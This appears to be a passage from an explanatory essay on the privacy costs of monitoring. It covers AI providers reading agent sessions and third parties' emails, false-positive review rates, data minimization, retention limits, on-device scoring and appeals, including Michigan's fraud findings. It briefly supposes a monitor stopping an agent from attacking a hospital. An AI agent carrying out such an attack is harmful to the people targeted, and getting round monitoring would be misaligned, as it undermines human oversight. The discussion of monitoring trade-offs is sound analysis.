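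An AI provider that monitors its models also monitors the people who use them. OpenAI's monitor for its coding agents, for example, would have read whatever the company's employees typed or shared at work. Members of the public may use the same kind of agent for more private matters, such as sorting medical bills, writing to a lawyer or asking about something they have told nobody else.

Much of what an agent reads belongs to other people. If a user asks it to tidy her inbox, the transcript will contain emails from friends and colleagues who never accepted the provider's terms and may not know that an AI was involved. They can't opt out, and their only benefit is a share in whatever safety the monitoring provides.

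The benefits of monitoring also go largely to people other than the users being monitored. If a monitor stops an agent from attacking a hospital, the hospital benefits and the provider avoids a scandal, but the users whose sessions it read gain little directly. Individuals usually have to accept the standard terms, though a large business customer may be able to negotiate.

Having software read sessions first reduces the intrusion, but staff still read the ones it flags by mistake. Suppose a provider handles 100 million sessions a day and its monitor wrongly flags one in 100,000. Staff would read about 1,000 innocent people's sessions every day. Some will belong to people whose work looks dangerous, such as novelists, security researchers and doctors who treat poisoning. Such users may learn to avoid certain questions, or switch to a model they run on their own computer, where no provider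 can monitor it.

A provider can protect users by hiding names before a reviewer sees a transcript, recording which staff open it, and using it only for safety. Each of these measures has drawbacks. For instance, a reviewer who can't link two sessions to the same person may miss a plan split across them.

### Collecting less and keeping it for less time

The CNIL's suggestion of weekly totals is an example of data minimization, the principle that an organization should collect only what it needs for a stated purpose. Weekly totals may be enough for coaching, but for security they could remove most of the evidence. Beadles and Cain found that short attacks show up mainly as activity at odd times, which a weekly total doesn't record. An employer could keep exact times for access to its most sensitive files and totals for everything else, but it would probably miss a short attack elsewhere.

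A retention limit deletes old evidence of both guilt and innocence. Many investment scams and the earliest of Anthropic's incidents came to light only after months, so a one-month limit would have erased the records. Anthropic's transcripts came from its own tests, though, so keeping them doesn't compromise any user's privacy. Organizations can set different limits for different records, and can delete detailed logs quickly while keeping any that someone has flagged. But they then can't search the deleted logs when they learn of a new kind of attack.

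The scoring can also be done on the person's own device. A bank's app could compare a customer's typing with a template stored on her phone and send the bank only the resulting score. A thief who broke into the bank's servers would find no typing data. But the bank could not examine the typing behind a disputed score or use it to train a better model. Malicious software on the phone might also send a false score that looks normal, and the bank would have no raw data to check it against.

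Alerts can also go only to the person concerned, as when software warns an employee that she is about to email a customer list to the wrong address. The Commission's draft treats this as support for the worker and therefore doesn't classify it as high-risk. Such alerts should catch many mistakes, but they won't stop an employee who means to send the list.

Appeals reduce detection less than the other limits do, provided the organization can hold a payment or restrict access while it decides. An accused person needs to know what the accusation is, have time to answer it, and be able to reach someone who can reverse the decision. Explaining an accusation may teach a real fraudster what to avoid next time. An agency can limit this risk by disclosing the facts it relies on, such as the weeks it thinks the accused person worked, without revealing how its software chose the case.

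Appeals also provide evidence about the monitor's accuracy. In Michigan, the auditor found that only 8 percent of appealed fraud findings were upheld. Innocent people are more likely to appeal, so that figure could have exaggerated the error rate. The agency could have settled the question by checking ten of the computer's unreviewed findings at random before it collected any money. At the error rate the state later found, about nine of the ten would have been wrong.
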